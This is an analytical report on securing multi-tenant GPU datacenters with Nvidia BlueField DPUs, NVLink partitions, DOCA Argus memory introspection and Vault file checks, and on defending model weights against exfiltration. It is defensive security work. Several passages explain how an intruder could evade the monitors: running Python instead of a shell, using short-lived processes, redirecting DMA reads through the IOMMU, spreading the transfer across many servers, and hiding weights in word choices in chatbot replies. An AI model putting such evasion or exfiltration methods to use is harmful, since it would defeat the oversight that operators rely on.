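| East-west Ethernet with Astra | GPU servers across the datacenter | ConnectX-9 cards, with rules from the DPU |
| InfiniBand | GPU servers in clusters that use it instead of Ethernet | Membership keys that UFM assigns |
| NVLink | GPUs in the same rack or pair of racks | Partitions that NMX-C sets up in the GPUs and switches |

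NVLink is too big an exception to ignore. In the GB200, the generation that Nvidia's (2025) partitioning guide covers, each GPU has 18 NVLink links of 50 gigabytes per second, for a total of 900 gigabytes, or 7.2 terabits, per second. One of these older GPUs has as much NVLink bandwidth as all the Ethernet paths of a Vera Rubin tray combined, and a GB200 tray in a 72-GPU rack has four such GPUs.

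GPUs use NVLink to read and write each other's memory, so a tenant who could reach a neighbour's GPUs over it might be able to copy a model while it was running. A firewall on the DPU would not detect the copying.

To prevent it, NMX-C divides the GPUs into partitions. Each GPU belongs to at most one partition and has that partition's key, and only GPUs with the same key can communicate. NMX-C configures the routes in the GPUs and switches to match, and partitions don't share NVLink connections. According to Nvidia's switch manual, there is no communication path between GPUs in different partitions.

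Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* explains how to divide a 72-GPU rack in half. An administrator logs in to the rack's main NVLink switch, deletes the existing partition, creates two empty ones and assigns 36 GPUs to each. The GPUs then need a reset, because they report the wrong partition without one. Nvidia calls partitioning "one piece of the puzzle", since it doesn't separate tenants on other networks or in storage.

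The partition that the administrator deletes is the default NVLink partition, which contains all the GPUs in a GB200 rack and lets them share memory. Under NICo, the DPU has the opposite default and keeps a server off tenant networks until it has a tenant's configuration. An operator who set up Ethernet correctly but forgot about NVLink could leave two tenants' GPUs in the same partition.

NICo reduces this risk by creating partitions automatically. Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning* describes a monitor that, by default, runs every minute and compares the actual partitions with what tenants have rented. A server cannot go to a new tenant until its GPUs have left the old partition. To save work, the monitor fully checks a rack only every ten minutes if NICo's own records for it have not changed, so it might take that long to detect a change that someone made directly on the switch.

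Nvidia lists this feature as supported only on GB200 servers. Version 2.1 of NICo can also detect NVLink on GB300 and "VR" (presumably Vera Rubin) systems, but that does not show that it can divide those connections between tenants. Nvidia's most detailed public instructions for NVLink separation cover racks older than Vera Rubin, the platform its Astra claims are about.

Partitions also don't cover every path between GPUs. In a GB200 tray, two GPUs share a main processor and can both use part of its memory if the operator enables Extended GPU Memory. The GPUs reach that memory over a direct link to the processor, not over NVLink, and bypass one of the checks that normally keep virtual machines apart. Nvidia acknowledges that this breaks isolation if the GPUs belong to different tenants. It advises operators to put both GPUs in the same partition, and to turn the feature off when a partition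 includes only part of a tray. A tenant who rents whole trays avoids the problem.

Nvidia suggests that many customers can do without partitions because a job scheduler and IMEX, a service that manages the sharing of GPU memory between servers, often provide enough isolation. According to Nvidia's *Slurm Workload Management*, running IMEX separately for each job prevents one user's job from reading the memory of another user's job on a different server. That seems adequate for colleagues who share a cluster that their employer administers. It is much less convincing for rival tenants on bare metal, because IMEX runs on the compute trays, which the tenants fully control.

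### What Nvidia and others have tested

Nvidia's announcement of Astra describes a design but reports no tests of it. The announcement also says cloud providers already use BlueField to manage north-south traffic, but does not name them.

Nvidia provides a network separation test for BlueField-3 that operators can repeat. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) puts two bare-metal servers on each of two private networks, RED and BLUE. The test uses the VPC OVN networking service instead of HBN, but DPF deploys it in the same way and puts the cards in zero-trust mode. The operator measures traffic between servers on the same network, then checks that RED and BLUE servers cannot reach each other.

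This is a useful check that the operator has configured the cards correctly. It is a weak security test, because the servers don't attack the DPU or try to change its rules. It also doesn't cover Astra or NVLink.

Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory independently tested BlueField-3's performance in *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026). They took five programs that exchange many small messages and moved the message routing from the host to the DPU's Arm cores. Three programs ran between 1.13 and 1.55 times as fast as before, one stayed about the same, and one slowed to 0.83 times its original speed.

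The programs that gained most did a lot of work on the host for each message they sent. The two that communicated most heavily gained nothing, because the DPU's cores and memory could not keep up. Wahlgren and colleagues also found that routing on the DPU caused 625 times as much memory traffic, because the card could not place incoming data directly in its processor's cache.

The experiment supports Nvidia's choice to run rules in the network hardware, though it did not test isolation. GPU clusters communicate heavily, and the Arm cores on a BlueField-3 would be a bottleneck if they had to process every message. Running the rules in hardware does require the operator to trust that hardware.

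NICo's code is public, so outsiders can check how it handles a change of tenant, including whether it contains a step for GPU memory that is missing from the instructions. But they cannot tell from the code whether a ConnectX-9 card or an NVLink switch applies the rules it receives.

### Depending on one vendor

Astra gives operators one place to set the rules for both Ethernet networks. That should reduce mistakes, such as removing a tenant from the north-south network but leaving it connected to the east-west GPU network. Astra also makes the DPU a more valuable target. An attacker who took over a server's DPU could already control that server's north-south traffic, but with Astra they could also rewrite the rules for the much larger east-west network.

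The systems that manage the DPUs are even more valuable, because they control thousands of cards. For zero-trust deployments, DPF requires every DPU it manages to have the same BMC administrator password (Nvidia, *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services*, 2026). Someone who stole that password and got onto the management network could take over all of them. NICo also uses site-wide BMC credentials, although it gives each device its own firmware password. Operators who use either program should guard the management network at least as carefully as the tenants' networks.

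NVLink has a separate controller, so an attacker who breaks into the DPU does not automatically gain access to NVLink. But Nvidia makes that controller as well as the GPUs, the switches and both kinds of network card. If a flaw in Nvidia's development process or signing keys affected several of these products, the separate controls could fail together. A datacenter with equipment from several makers would be harder to run but less exposed to this kind of failure.

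Tenants in an AI factory also have to trust more companies than Amazon's customers do. Amazon both designs and operates the Nitro cards. With BlueField, the tenant relies on Nvidia to build the boundary correctly and on the operator to configure it, and mistakes can be missed if each company leaves them to the other. For example, Nvidia offers zero-trust mode, attestation and NVLink partitions, but the operator has to turn on the first two and replace the default partitioning.

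An operator that built its controls this way would find it difficult to replace Nvidia. Astra relies on direct links between Nvidia's cards, and the services on the DPU use Nvidia's DOCA software, so another maker's DPU would need equivalent links and software. An operator dissatisfied with Nvidia's security could still add its own checks at the datacenter's switches, but those would not cover traffic that stays within a rack's NVLink network.

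## Watching the host with DOCA Argus and BlueGuard

A DPU's network rules limit which machines a server can reach, but they do not show which programs are running on it. If an intruder sends a stolen model over a connection that the rules allow, the operator needs another way to detect the theft. One option is introspection, in which the DPU reads the host's memory over the PCIe link to infer what the host is doing. Nvidia sells a service for this, DOCA Argus, and a team mostly from Nvidia has published a research design called BlueGuard.

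### How an intruder hides from software on the host

Security software on a server usually finds out what is running by querying the kernel, the core of the operating system. An intruder with administrator rights can switch that software off, but the operator may notice that its reports have stopped. An intruder who can alter the kernel can instead leave the security software running and change the results the kernel returns, so that they omit the malicious program. Software that hides this way is called a rootkit. According to *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016), security software on the host cannot detect such an attack, because it works correctly only if the kernel is intact.

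A device that reads memory directly does not have to rely on what the kernel reports. Copilot, an early system that the survey covers, read kernel memory by DMA over the PCI bus and displayed it on a second machine. The second machine added cost and inconvenience, and systems of this kind could detect a rootkit but not intervene. A DPU largely solves both problems because it is already in the server and can cut an infected host off from the north-south network.

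### From raw memory to an alert

The host's memory is a very long row of bytes, and nothing in it marks which ones describe a running program. Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* outlines how Argus interprets them. Combined with the way Linux stores its processes (running programs), the procedure is roughly this:

1. Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the host. The layout of the kernel's data differs between versions, so a wrong guess would turn everything that follows into nonsense.
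2. It loads a memory map for that version, which gives the location of the important structures and of the fields inside them. If no prepared map exists, Argus generates one, which makes it slower to start.
3. It finds the process list. Linux keeps a record of each process, and each record contains the address of the next, so a monitor can start at the first and follow the chain.
4. It copies the structures it needs by DMA. The host's processor does none of this work.
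5. It decodes the copies. Addresses in a process's record lead to its threads, open files and network connections, so Argus can link a connection to the program that opened it.
6. A policy engine compares the results with its rules. These can cover a program's location, the arguments that started it, and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
7. Argus reports routine activity as an event and a likely threat as an alert. It then waits for a period that the operator sets and scans again.

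The comparison in the sixth step works best for containers, which package a program with the files it needs. AI companies often start many containers from the same image, and Nvidia reasons that these should all behave alike. Argus can therefore take its expected hashes from the original image. The operator can also supply a list of approved programs and libraries.

An example program for App Shield, Nvidia's library for reading host memory from a DPU, takes its expected hashes from the host itself. According to Nvidia, the program hashes the read-only memory pages of a chosen process, then checks the loaded pages at regular intervals. This would detect later tampering with the process, but if the process was already infected when first hashed, the program would accept the infected version as normal.

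### What BlueGuard adds

*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for running this kind of monitoring quickly on a DPU. Eight of the nine authors work at Nvidia, which makes the DPU they used, and the ninth is unaffiliated. They presented it at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference on computer security.

Cloud providers already monitor virtual machines from outside, usually with software on the same server. Orenbach and colleagues argue that such software either competes with customers' virtual machines for processor time or performs poorly. It also can't inspect the hypervisor or a bare-metal server. BlueGuard instead relies on the DPU's physical isolation and can read the memory of both the hypervisor and its virtual machines. This makes it useful when an attacker has broken into the hypervisor, because a monitor running inside the hypervisor could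 not be trusted to detect the attack.

Reading the kernel's data quickly is difficult because much of it is stored in chains of records, each holding the address of the next. The DPU must wait for one record to arrive before it can request the next, so the delays add up. For example, following a chain of 1,000 processes would take 2 milliseconds if each read took 2 microseconds, but 100 milliseconds if each read took 100 microseconds.

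BlueGuard shortens individual reads by using the DPU's hardware directly, without going through its operating system. While one read is under way, BlueGuard's software can switch to another task, such as following a chain in a different virtual machine, instead of waiting for memory. Orenbach and colleagues report delays on the scale of microseconds. They also introduce "delta introspection", which detects changes in the host's state faster.

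In tests on a BlueField-2, a DPU two generations older than BlueField-4, BlueGuard detected threats 4.3 times as fast as earlier work and monitored tens of virtual machines at once without hindering the host's performance. It could also isolate infected machines at the network level, which Copilot could not do.

These results are good evidence that a DPU can monitor a busy server without slowing it down, but weaker evidence of security, because a detection speedup does not measure how many attacks the system misses. An attacker who knows how BlueGuard works might also behave differently from ordinary malware. A test by a team outside Nvidia, with attackers who tried to evade the monitor, would be more convincing.

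### Argus as Nvidia sells it

Nvidia's software catalogue dates version 1.0.0 of *DOCA Argus* (2025) to September 2025 and version 1.4.0 to July 2026. Argus now needs a BlueField-3 or later card in DPU mode, and one card can monitor the whole server. An earlier version of Nvidia's guide to Argus listed support only for hosts with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. The current version also lists Arm processors, such as the Vera processors in Nvidia's newest racks. Argus works only with Linux hosts, and Nvidia has tested it only with KVM-based hypervisors.

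Besides detecting intruders, Argus reports which containers are running, which GPUs each workload uses, and the hashes of container images. Other software can look up those hashes in public or company databases to identify the models and AI agents on a server. Nvidia's storage product, Vault, uses Argus to identify the process behind each file request. Nvidia (2026) says that Sentry, its gateway for AI agents, also monitors activity from an isolated hardware layer.

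In a 2026 post about its DOCA security software, Nvidia claims that DOCA on BlueField-4 detects threats "up to 1,000x faster than software-only agentless approaches". An agentless tool needs no program on the host. The post does not describe a test, name the software used for comparison or specify the kind of threat.

No published test supports Nvidia's claim of a 1,000-fold speedup. The closest measurement is BlueGuard's 4.3-fold speedup, but BlueGuard is a different system and ran on an older card. Nvidia's claim could be true for a particular comparison, such as with a tool that inspects a copy of each server every few minutes, but that would be little evidence of Argus's advantage over a good alternative. Operators have no good reason to rely on the number until Nvidia explains it.

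Nvidia's claim about overhead is more believable. The earlier guide calls Argus "zero-overhead", and StorageReview's *NVIDIA DOCA Argus Enhances AI Security with Real-Time Threat Detection* repeats the phrase. The reads use some memory and PCIe bandwidth, so the overhead cannot be exactly zero, but it is probably too small to affect the host noticeably. If Argus copied 10 kilobytes for each of 1,000 processes 20 times a second, it would use 200 megabytes a second on a link that can carry tens of gigabytes a second.

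### An unexpected shell in an inference container

Suppose a container runs a chatbot's inference server, the program that feeds users' questions to the model. An attacker finds a bug in the server and sends a request that makes it start bash, a common Linux shell. The shell takes its commands over a connection to the attacker's computer, a setup called a reverse shell.

At its next scan, Argus finds a process that wasn't there before and reports it as an event. The record shows which container the process belongs to and which process started it. A new process is not suspicious in itself, so the useful information comes from the comparisons:

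| What Argus finds | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Bash was not in the container's original image, or the file has changed | High-severity alert for a foreign binary |
| Bash was in the image, but its location or arguments are not the expected ones | High-severity alert for a binary that ran "not as intended" |
| The shell's input comes from a remote connection | High-severity alert for a reverse shell, with the address and the amount of data transferred |
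| The attacker types commands | An event with each command and its time |
| The attacker clears the shell's history | High-severity alert |

Argus can read the command history only of bash, so the attacker could conceal commands by using a different shell. The reverse-shell alert should still work, because it depends on where a process gets its input.

By default, Argus writes its reports only to log files on the DPU. The operator has to connect it to the security team's system and decide how to respond to alerts. One sensible response is to block the server's outside connections at the DPU but leave the server running, so that investigators can examine its memory.

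A careful attacker would avoid starting a shell. Many inference servers are written in Python, and an attacker who can make the existing process run extra lines of Python does not need a new program. The hash of the Python interpreter would still match, because it identifies the interpreter, not the code the interpreter runs. Argus does report new areas of memory that contain executable code, which could reveal other attacks that don't start a new program. However, some AI software generates code while it runs, so normal operation may trigger the same reports.

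AI agents are harder to monitor this way than inference servers. An agent may start shells and run unfamiliar commands as part of its job, and two agents from the same image can do completely different things. The operator then has to accept many false alarms or approve so many actions that an attacker could hide among them.

### Processes that end between scans

Argus takes repeated readings of memory, so it can miss anything that starts and finishes between two of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it scans once a second and a malicious process lasts 50 milliseconds. If the process starts at a random moment and each scan is instantaneous, the chance of catching it is:

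50 ms ÷ 1,000 ms = 5%

The more often the process runs, the more likely a scan is to catch it. If it runs 14 times at unrelated moments, the chance that at least one scan catches it is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. After 45 runs it is about 90%. An attacker who needs only one run, perhaps to copy a password, will usually escape detection.

The chance of catching a single run rises in direct proportion to scan frequency, reaching 50% with a scan every 100 milliseconds and approaching certainty with one every 50 milliseconds. Argus lets operators set the delay between scans in milliseconds, but each scan also takes time. If a scan takes 60 milliseconds and the delay is 40, the full cycle is 100 milliseconds. Even with no delay, the cycle would take 60 milliseconds, and Argus would sometimes miss this process.

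BlueGuard's faster reads help here because they allow more scans in the same time, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Nvidia's guide describes no separate mechanism for catching short-lived processes in Argus, so the operator's main tool is the delay setting.

Some short-lived programs do leave traces. If the attacker types a command into a bash session that stays open, the command remains in the session's history after the program has ended. Argus also records a counter that goes up whenever a process replaces its own program with another, so it can detect that a surviving process did so between scans. A program that starts without a shell, reads a file and exits might leave neither trace.

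Software in the host's kernel can record every process, however brief, because the kernel can notify it each time one starts. However, an intruder can disable or deceive that software. Argus is harder to disable but misses short events. An operator who can use both should compare their results, because a process that Argus finds in memory but the host's own list omits is a strong sign of a rootkit.

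### What the intruder can still influence

Argus does not rely on the kernel to report its own state, but it still has to interpret data that the kernel wrote. Researchers call the difference between raw bytes and their meaning the semantic gap, the subject of *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025). The gap causes errors even without an attack. Linux uses locks to stop two parts of the kernel from changing the same list at once, and *A Survey of Stealth Malware* notes that a device reading by DMA cannot take those locks. The list might therefore change during a scan, and the monitor could follow an address to a record that no longer exists.

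An intruder in the kernel can cause errors deliberately, for example by removing a process from the process list while the kernel continues to run it. Argus has a high-severity alert for hidden processes, although the guide does not explain how Argus detects them. A monitor can generally find such a process by comparing structures that should agree, such as the process list and the queue of tasks waiting for the processor. An intruder who altered all of them consistently would be harder to catch, but would also risk crashing the server.

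The memory map is another weak point. Linux has a compile-time option to shuffle the layout of important kernel structures, and a tenant who installs a kernel built this way on bare metal could make the prepared maps useless. If Argus cannot generate a map automatically, Nvidia instructs administrators to create one on the host and copy it to the DPU. They should do this before a tenant or an intruder has controlled the host, since a compromised host could supply a false map.

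The most serious dependence is on the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach. Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service* requires a bare-metal host to have its IOMMU off or in passthrough mode, in which devices use real memory addresses without translation. Either setting removes a protection against all malicious devices, not only the DPU. On bare metal, the tenant controls these settings. Nvidia's deployment guide for zero-trust mode is therefore misleading when it says that Argus works "without any active part from the user or the host", because this is true only if the host already has the right settings.

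An intruder who controls a bare-metal server's kernel could in principle use the IOMMU to interfere with Argus. The intruder could block the DPU's reads, but this should cause errors that an attentive operator would investigate. A more skilled intruder might program the IOMMU to redirect the reads to a clean copy of the kernel's data. Nvidia claims in its post that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies that BlueField enforces. This may be right for the network rules, which do not depend on the host, but it is too strong for memory monitoring on bare metal. Argus is better protected on a server with virtual machines, because the hypervisor controls the IOMMU and an intruder inside one virtual machine does not.

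Reading hostile data also puts the DPU at some risk. Argus has to decode structures that an intruder may have designed to trigger a bug, and Nvidia requires its container to run in privileged mode, which gives it far more access to the DPU than an ordinary container has. A bug in the decoder could therefore let an intruder on the host break into the DPU that is supposed to contain them. Argus can still be worth using, but it adds a complicated program to the trusted computing base.

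Argus reads the host's memory, but a running model's weights are in GPU memory. Argus reports each GPU's make, model and connections, and by default it also reports operating measurements every second, such as how heavily processes use the GPU. None of its listed reports cover the contents of GPU memory. If an intruder changed the weights there, Argus might detect the program that made the change, but not the change itself.

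### Reading tenants' memory

A monitor that can detect an intruder's program can also reveal a lot about a tenant. Nvidia has changed how it describes Argus's effect on privacy. In the first version of the guide, it promised that Argus "does not access or expose user data". In the next, it claimed more narrowly that Argus does not violate privacy because it takes information "only from kernel structures". The current guide contains neither sentence, but in its 2026 post Nvidia says that Argus preserves privacy by limiting its reports to operational and security information, "without exposing personally identifiable information".

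The narrower claim cannot be literally true, because the same version of the guide lists shell commands and command-line arguments among the things Argus reports. Bash keeps its history in its own memory, not in the kernel's, and Linux keeps a program's arguments in that program's memory.

The statement about personal information also needs qualification. Argus reports commands and file names, which can contain passwords or customers' names. It also reports the network addresses of the computers that a process connects to, which European law can treat as personal data. Its list of reports does not include users' conversations with a chatbot, but an operator should still handle its logs as sensitive data and not assume that Nvidia has removed everything private.

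The DPU's access to host memory is a larger concern than what Argus reports. Argus needs DMA access to the full system, so only its software keeps the operator from reading the prompts, files and keys in the host's memory. An operator, or an attacker who had taken over the DPU, could run a different program with the same access, and the tenant would probably never know. In an older post, Nvidia advertised that BlueField can inspect application data "without leaving a footprint of when and what data was accessed". This is useful against malware, which cannot detect the inspection and hide from it, but it also leaves an honest tenant with no record to check.

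AWS promises Nitro customers that its staff have no technical means of reading their content. An operator whose DPUs can read all of a tenant's memory cannot make the same promise. Tenants who accept monitoring could ask for attestation reports from the DPU and a contract that lists what data the operator collects and how long it keeps that data. Tenants who do not accept monitoring can use the IOMMU on bare metal to block the DPU from reading most of their memory, or rent virtual machines with encrypted memory, which Argus cannot read.

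## Guarding model weights and stored data

DOCA Argus can report a program that shouldn't be running on a server, but by the time someone reads the alert, the program may have copied the model's weights. In May 2026 Nvidia announced DOCA Vault, which uses Argus's readings to refuse a file request before any data arrives. Vault can protect weights only while they are being requested and sent from storage, so operators also need to limit what can leave a server afterwards.

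### From storage to the GPU

Suppose a tenant keeps a model with a trillion parameters on a shared storage system, in files that add up to 1 terabyte. With Vault in place, an inference server would load them roughly like this:

1. The inference server asks the host's operating system to open a weights file. The file appears to be on a local device, but that device is really the DPU.
2. The DPU decides whether to allow the request. If it does, it asks the remote storage system for the data.
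3. The data crosses the north-south network to the DPU, which writes it into the host's memory.
4. The inference server copies the weights from the host's memory to the GPUs.
5. The GPUs run the model and exchange results over NVLink and the east-west network.

The DPU can refuse access until it delivers the data in the third step. After that, a program can use or copy the weights without another file request.

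### How Vault checks a file request

Vault depends on DOCA SNAP, a service that makes remote storage look like a local disk or file system. A disk request specifies block numbers but does not identify a file. Amazon's EBS volumes work this way, and the Nitro card decrypts blocks for any program on the instance that can read the disk. A file system request identifies the file and the action, so the DPU can apply much finer access rules.

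For this, SNAP uses virtio-fs, a standard for sharing files with virtual machines that also works on bare metal. According to Nvidia's *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Service Guide*, the host's driver packs each file operation into a message, and software on the DPU translates it into a general file command. A module for the storage system in use, such as NFS, a common protocol for network files, then carries out the command. The DPU mounts the network file system itself, so the host does not need the password.

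Vault decides whether the command may go ahead. According to Nvidia, it combines the request with information from Argus about the process that made it, then applies the operator's policy for that process, file and action (such as OPEN, READ or WRITE).

Nvidia does not explain how Vault matches a request to a process. Virtio-fs requests include a process ID, but the host's kernel fills it in. If Vault relies on that ID, an intruder who controls the kernel could put the inference server's ID on another program's request. Argus would then find a genuine inference server with that ID. Nvidia claims that Vault keeps enforcing its policy even if the host's operating system is compromised. The policy should be safe on the DPU, but Vault might apply it to the wrong process.

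Argus scans memory at intervals, so a new program could ask for a file before the next scan. Vault would then have to wait for a new scan or refuse the request, because allowing unknown processes would make Vault easy to evade.

Nvidia says DOCA can enforce file policies at up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. By default, SNAP moves at most 160 kilobytes per request when it uses NFS over RDMA, a fast way of moving data between machines. At full speed that would be:

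100 GB/s ÷ 160 KB = 625,000 requests per second

A setting in SNAP raises the maximum to 1 megabyte, which cuts the number to about 100,000. Vault could reduce its work by checking a process only when it opens a file and reusing the result for later reads. But if an intruder took over the process after it opened the file, the process would keep its access. SADRA was built to catch similar out-of-date permissions. Nvidia's announcement doesn't include measurements of how often Vault checks processes or how much the checks slow it down.

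### One file, two programs

Suppose the operator's policy lets the inference server read a weights file but not change it, and lets no other program on the host open the file. The policy identifies the server by its container and the hash of its program.

When the inference server starts, it requests the file. Argus's readings show the expected program in the expected container, so Vault allows the request and the DPU fetches the data.

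Later, an intruder breaks into the host, gains administrator rights and runs rsync, a common copying tool, on the same file. Linux would normally allow this, because an administrator can read almost any file. The request reaches the DPU as before, but this time Argus's readings point to rsync. Its hash is not in the policy, so Vault refuses the request and the copy fails. The operator also learns that something is wrong, since no copying tool should be opening that file.

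Renaming rsync would not help the intruder, because the program's hash would stay the same. The intruder would do better to bypass the DPU's file service and connect to the storage system over the network. The DPU carries that traffic too, but the operator has to write a network rule to block it. The storage system should also accept connections only from the DPUs, in case the host has another way to reach it.

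Nvidia says Vault can also restrict which programs run on the host. WWT, a technology company that works with Nvidia on these systems, recommends testing this by running agents' programs from remote NFS storage. The host then has to load each program through the DPU, which can block any that are not on an approved list. This could stop an intruder from starting new tools kept on that storage. It would not stop code already in memory, or an approved Python interpreter that runs the intruder's instructions.

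### What an intruder can still take

The biggest weakness is that an authorized process keeps its permissions after an intruder takes it over. If the intruder makes the inference server read the weights and send them out, the read looks legitimate to Vault because the server is authorized to read that file. Vault can still limit the damage by preventing the server from reading another model's files or saving a copy to shared storage.

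Copies of the weights can also remain in the host's memory, because Linux often caches files after reading them. Nvidia's optimized virtio-fs driver can keep the host's cached view accurate when the remote files change. An ordinary program would normally still have to open the file, so Vault could deny it access, but an intruder who controls the kernel could copy the cached data without opening the file.

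GPUDirect Storage moves data directly between storage and the GPUs, which avoids leaving a full copy of the weights in the host's memory. The host still has to request the file, so the DPU could still check the request. However, the setup in Nvidia's guide turns off the IOMMU, which protects the host's memory from malicious devices, and a Linux feature that makes the kernel harder to attack by randomizing its location in memory.

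Once the weights are in GPU memory, Vault cannot stop an intruder from copying or altering them. Confidential computing can prevent the operator's software from accessing that memory, but the inference server still has to use the weights, so an intruder who controls that server may be able to use them too.

WWT explains that Vault runs mainly on the DPU of the server that requests the data, because Argus can identify the requesting process there. A storage administrator who copies files directly from the storage system bypasses that DPU. Encrypting the files with a key the administrator does not have would be a better defence against such theft.

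### Vault and object storage

Many AI companies keep weights and training data in object storage instead of file systems. A program fetches an object by sending a web request, usually through S3, an interface that Amazon created and other companies have adopted. The program does not need to open a file on the host, so Vault has no virtio-fs request to check. If the program encrypts its connection, the DPU cannot read the object's name from the network traffic either.

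MinIO (2026), which makes object storage, announced that its products with Vault would let companies "enforce continuous, inline security at the S3 layer". Lockwood disputes this, arguing that Vault depends on virtio-fs and handles only files. His technical objection is sound, though he has a commercial interest. He works for VAST Data, which also sells storage for these systems, and discloses that he helped design its architecture for Nvidia's platform.

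MinIO's own announcement supports him. The company writes that it "is working to extend" Vault's enforcement to objects, which suggests that it had not finished. In the same announcement, Jason Hardy, an Nvidia vice president, praises the combination of MinIO and Vault for making object storage secure. Cloudian, another object-storage company, announced that its HyperStore product would also support Vault.

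Nvidia's technical descriptions of Vault are more careful than its partners' announcements. Nvidia (2026) introduced Vault to control access to files, and its later post calls Vault "purpose-built for file-based, AI-native storage". WWT writes that BlueField-4 handles both file and object traffic, but it also describes Vault as file-based. In October 2026 Nvidia described Sentry, a software framework that monitors AI agents and controls what they can reach. Sentry's gateway, Tower, checks agents' network requests, whereas Vault checks access to files. None of these descriptions shows that Vault supports S3.

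Vera BlueField-4 STX also includes DOCA Flow and Argus, which do not need a file system, so Lockwood goes too far when he concludes that MinIO is incompatible with the whole platform. An operator could probably even use Vault with object storage, because SNAP accepts custom modules for new kinds of storage, and a developer could write one that translates file requests into S3 requests on the DPU. Programs would then have to open files on the host, and the operator would have to block their direct connections to the object store.

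Vault's readiness is also unclear. Nvidia expected its partners to offer STX systems in the second half of 2026 and warned that many features would come on a "when-and-if-available" basis. WWT's article refers to a Vault proof of concept. Nvidia's *Changes and New Features*, the release notes for DOCA 3.5.0, list improvements to Argus but do not mention Vault. On its DOCA product page, Nvidia gives Argus and SNAP as examples of production-ready services. Vault may be available to selected customers, but an operator should see it working before relying on it.

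### Stored inference context

A KV cache stores inference context as keys and values, which are sets of numbers that a language model computes for each piece of text it reads. The model reuses them each time it generates a word. Keeping them is especially useful for agents that work on one task for hours.

The cache should get the same protection as the conversation itself, because someone who had a user's cache and the same model could load the cache and ask the model to repeat the text. With an open-weight model, the thief would not need to steal the weights.

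GPU memory is too small to hold the cache for every conversation, so CMX moves caches to shared flash storage. Nvidia says the processor in the storage system keeps track of the cached data, enforces each tenant's policy and handles data protection. In that description, Nvidia does not say whether CMX encrypts the caches, who holds the keys or how long CMX keeps old data.

Nvidia says Vault also protects context memory. But CMX does not present its flash as an ordinary disk, and another program, DOCA Memos, manages and shares the caches. Vault's checks apply to file requests, so they might not cover this traffic. WWT advises buyers to examine memory protection on CMX as well as file storage.

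A tenant's own inference software has to keep one chatbot user away from another user's cache. Both users belong to the same tenant, so even perfect separation between tenants would not separate them. If the software shares caches between users to save time, an unusually fast reply might reveal that someone else has already sent the same text.

Encrypting each tenant's data with a separate key would limit the damage from a stolen drive or a mistake in the access rules. *VAST Data’s Zero Trust Framework for Agentic AI* (Nieh, Rodriguez and Lockwood, 2026) describes a storage system that does this with keys the customers hold, so the storage operator cannot read the stored data. However, the cache must be unencrypted when the model uses it.

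Deleting a document does not remove what a model has already read from it. Nieh and colleagues describe an agent that read personal information before someone deleted it from storage. The information may remain in the agent's context, and the agent may pass it on. They propose using Argus to detect this misuse and then shutting down the agent. Argus is a poor fit for this because it reports on things like processes, files and connections, not the meaning of what a model has in memory. It would be more reliable to record which caches came from which documents and delete them together.

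### Limits on outbound traffic

A thief still has to get the weights out of the datacenter. Operators can make this harder by using DOCA Flow, Nvidia's library for programming a BlueField card's network hardware, to turn the card into a firewall that tracks connections. They might let an inference server connect only to its storage and to the machines that relay users' questions. The firewall also works on encrypted traffic, because it checks addresses and ports and does not need to read the contents.

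A thief would then have to use a permitted connection. The operator can make this slow by limiting how much data leaves. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and dividing by the speed gives the time to copy it:

| Outbound speed | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second, the full speed of BlueField-4 | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2.2 hours |
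| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days |

At full speed, the theft would be over before anyone could respond. If it took nine days, a security team would have a reasonable chance of noticing, as long as somebody was watching for it. A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights. For example, storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the transfer time but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

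An inference server has to receive a lot of data to load model weights but needs to send very little to the outside world. A DPU could therefore allow fast reads from storage while restricting traffic to users to a low rate. Nvidia's descriptions of Flow focus on which connections to allow and do not present rate limits as a defence against theft.

A thief who controls many servers can get around a limit on each DPU. If the thief sends a different part of the model through each of 100 servers at 10 megabits per second, the total is 1 gigabit per second and the copy takes 2.2 hours again. The thief could first distribute the parts to those servers over the east-west network, where most traffic does not pass through the DPU. To prevent such a combined transfer, the operator needs to limit total traffic at the edge of the datacenter or add up the measurements from every DPU.

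*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the US research institute RAND, contains the most detailed public recommendations on protecting weights. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights. It also recommends confidential computing and programmes against insider threats.

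To protect against the most capable states, Nevo and colleagues recommend physically limiting the bandwidth between the outside world and the devices or networks that hold weights. They do not place these limits at a DPU. A cable with a fixed maximum bandwidth would be safer than a limit set on a DPU, because an intruder who took over the DPU could change the setting.

Anthropic has used a similar idea. When it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the secure computing environments that hold its model weights. Its systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. It described the limits as applying to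 whole environments, not individual servers, and did not mention DPUs.

The limit can't be lower than the traffic the service needs. If a popular chatbot generates a million tokens (pieces of words) per second, and each token is four bytes of text, its answers alone need 32 megabits per second. A thief who could replace all of that text with weights would need about 2.9 days to send 1 terabyte. Users would notice nonsensical answers, so a careful thief would hide the data in answers that still read normally, for example by choosing between equally plausible words.

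*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's responses. A language model normally picks words partly at random, so a thief who controls the inference server can hide a message in the choice of words. A trusted verifier that knows the random numbers the server was supposed to use can run the model again and check whether the server should have picked those words. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic sometimes change the output of an uncompromised server, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can still hide a little data in them.

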